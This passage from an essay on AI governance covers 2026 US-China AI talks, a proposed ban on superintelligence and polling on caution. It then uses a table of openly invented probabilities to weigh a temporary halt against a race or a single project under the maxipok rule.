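The United States and China agreed to much more modest measures. Their September summit created regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), and they also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The talks would cover how to test models before release but included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott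 Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

By early December neither government had publicly accepted a training limit, a halt or a joint project. The incident channel resembles the first stage of MIRI's plan, which is transparency and building confidence, but it doesn't restrict anyone.

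Some American politicians want to go further than MIRI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill introduced in September that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry. The same week, Andrea Miotti, who co-proposed MAGIC, argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning.

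### Public opinion

Polls suggest that Americans like the idea of caution about AI. In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults and found that 51% would support a pause on some AI research and 25% would oppose one. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was "proven safe and controllable", or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

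These questions mention few of the drawbacks. People who want proof of safety may be unwilling to wait thirty years for it, or to let foreign inspectors examine their country's computers.

Pollsters have asked about the trade between freedom and safety more directly in surveys on terrorism. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked samples of about 1,500 Americans whether they worry more that anti-terrorism policies go too far in restricting civil liberties or that they do not go far enough to protect the country. In July 2013, just after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance, 47% chose the first answer and 35% the second. In December 2015, after attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, 28% chose the first and 56% the second. A permanent system based on the 2015 result would have conflicted with the view that more respondents held in 2013 and might hold again.

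### Temporary halts and permanent control

A halt can be a counterexample to maxipok only if the rule recommends it. The table uses invented probabilities to compare the main proposals.

| | Unrestricted race | Temporary halt | Single project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and the future is worthless | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Permanent tyranny | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| Nobody ever lifts the halt | 0% | 5% | 0% |
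| OK outcome | 85% | 89% | 84% |

Under Maxipok, the halt is the best option here, and would remain so unless its chance of becoming permanent rose above 9%. But if the race carried no risk of tyranny, it would have a 90% chance of an OK outcome and would rank above the halt. The choice between them can therefore depend on whether an unregulated race also concentrates power. The single project would rank above the race if the project's risk of tyranny were below 9%, and above the halt if that risk were below 5%.

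A halt to AI development is a poor counterexample to maxipok because little of the future is lost if the halt ends. Twenty years is a tiny fraction of a billion years, so maximising expected value and following maxipok nearly always lead to the same decision about a halt. The restrictions on researchers are serious, but they are closer to the existing limits on nuclear work than to making everyone wear a camera. People who would die waiting for better medicine have a stronger complaint than the researchers, but it is left out under maxipok, as it is for any long pause.

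By contrast, a ban that lasted forever would cause permanent stagnation, which is not an OK outcome, if humanity could not reach technological maturity without superintelligence. If humanity could get there more slowly by other means, the ban might be an acceptable trade for safety, or it might permanently lower the value of the future by a moderate amount. Only the last possibility has the same form as Strong World Government.

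The word "permanent" in a law is a poor guide to which of these will happen. A later Congress could repeal Sanders's ban with an ordinary vote, while MIRI's temporary halt would need both superpowers to agree before the council could relax it. If they instead had to renew the limits every five years, the limits would lapse unless both agreed to keep them. With a 90% chance of success at each renewal, the limits would have only about a 14% chance of lasting a century and a 27% chance of lapsing before twenty years were up, whether or not anyone had learned to build superintelligence safely.
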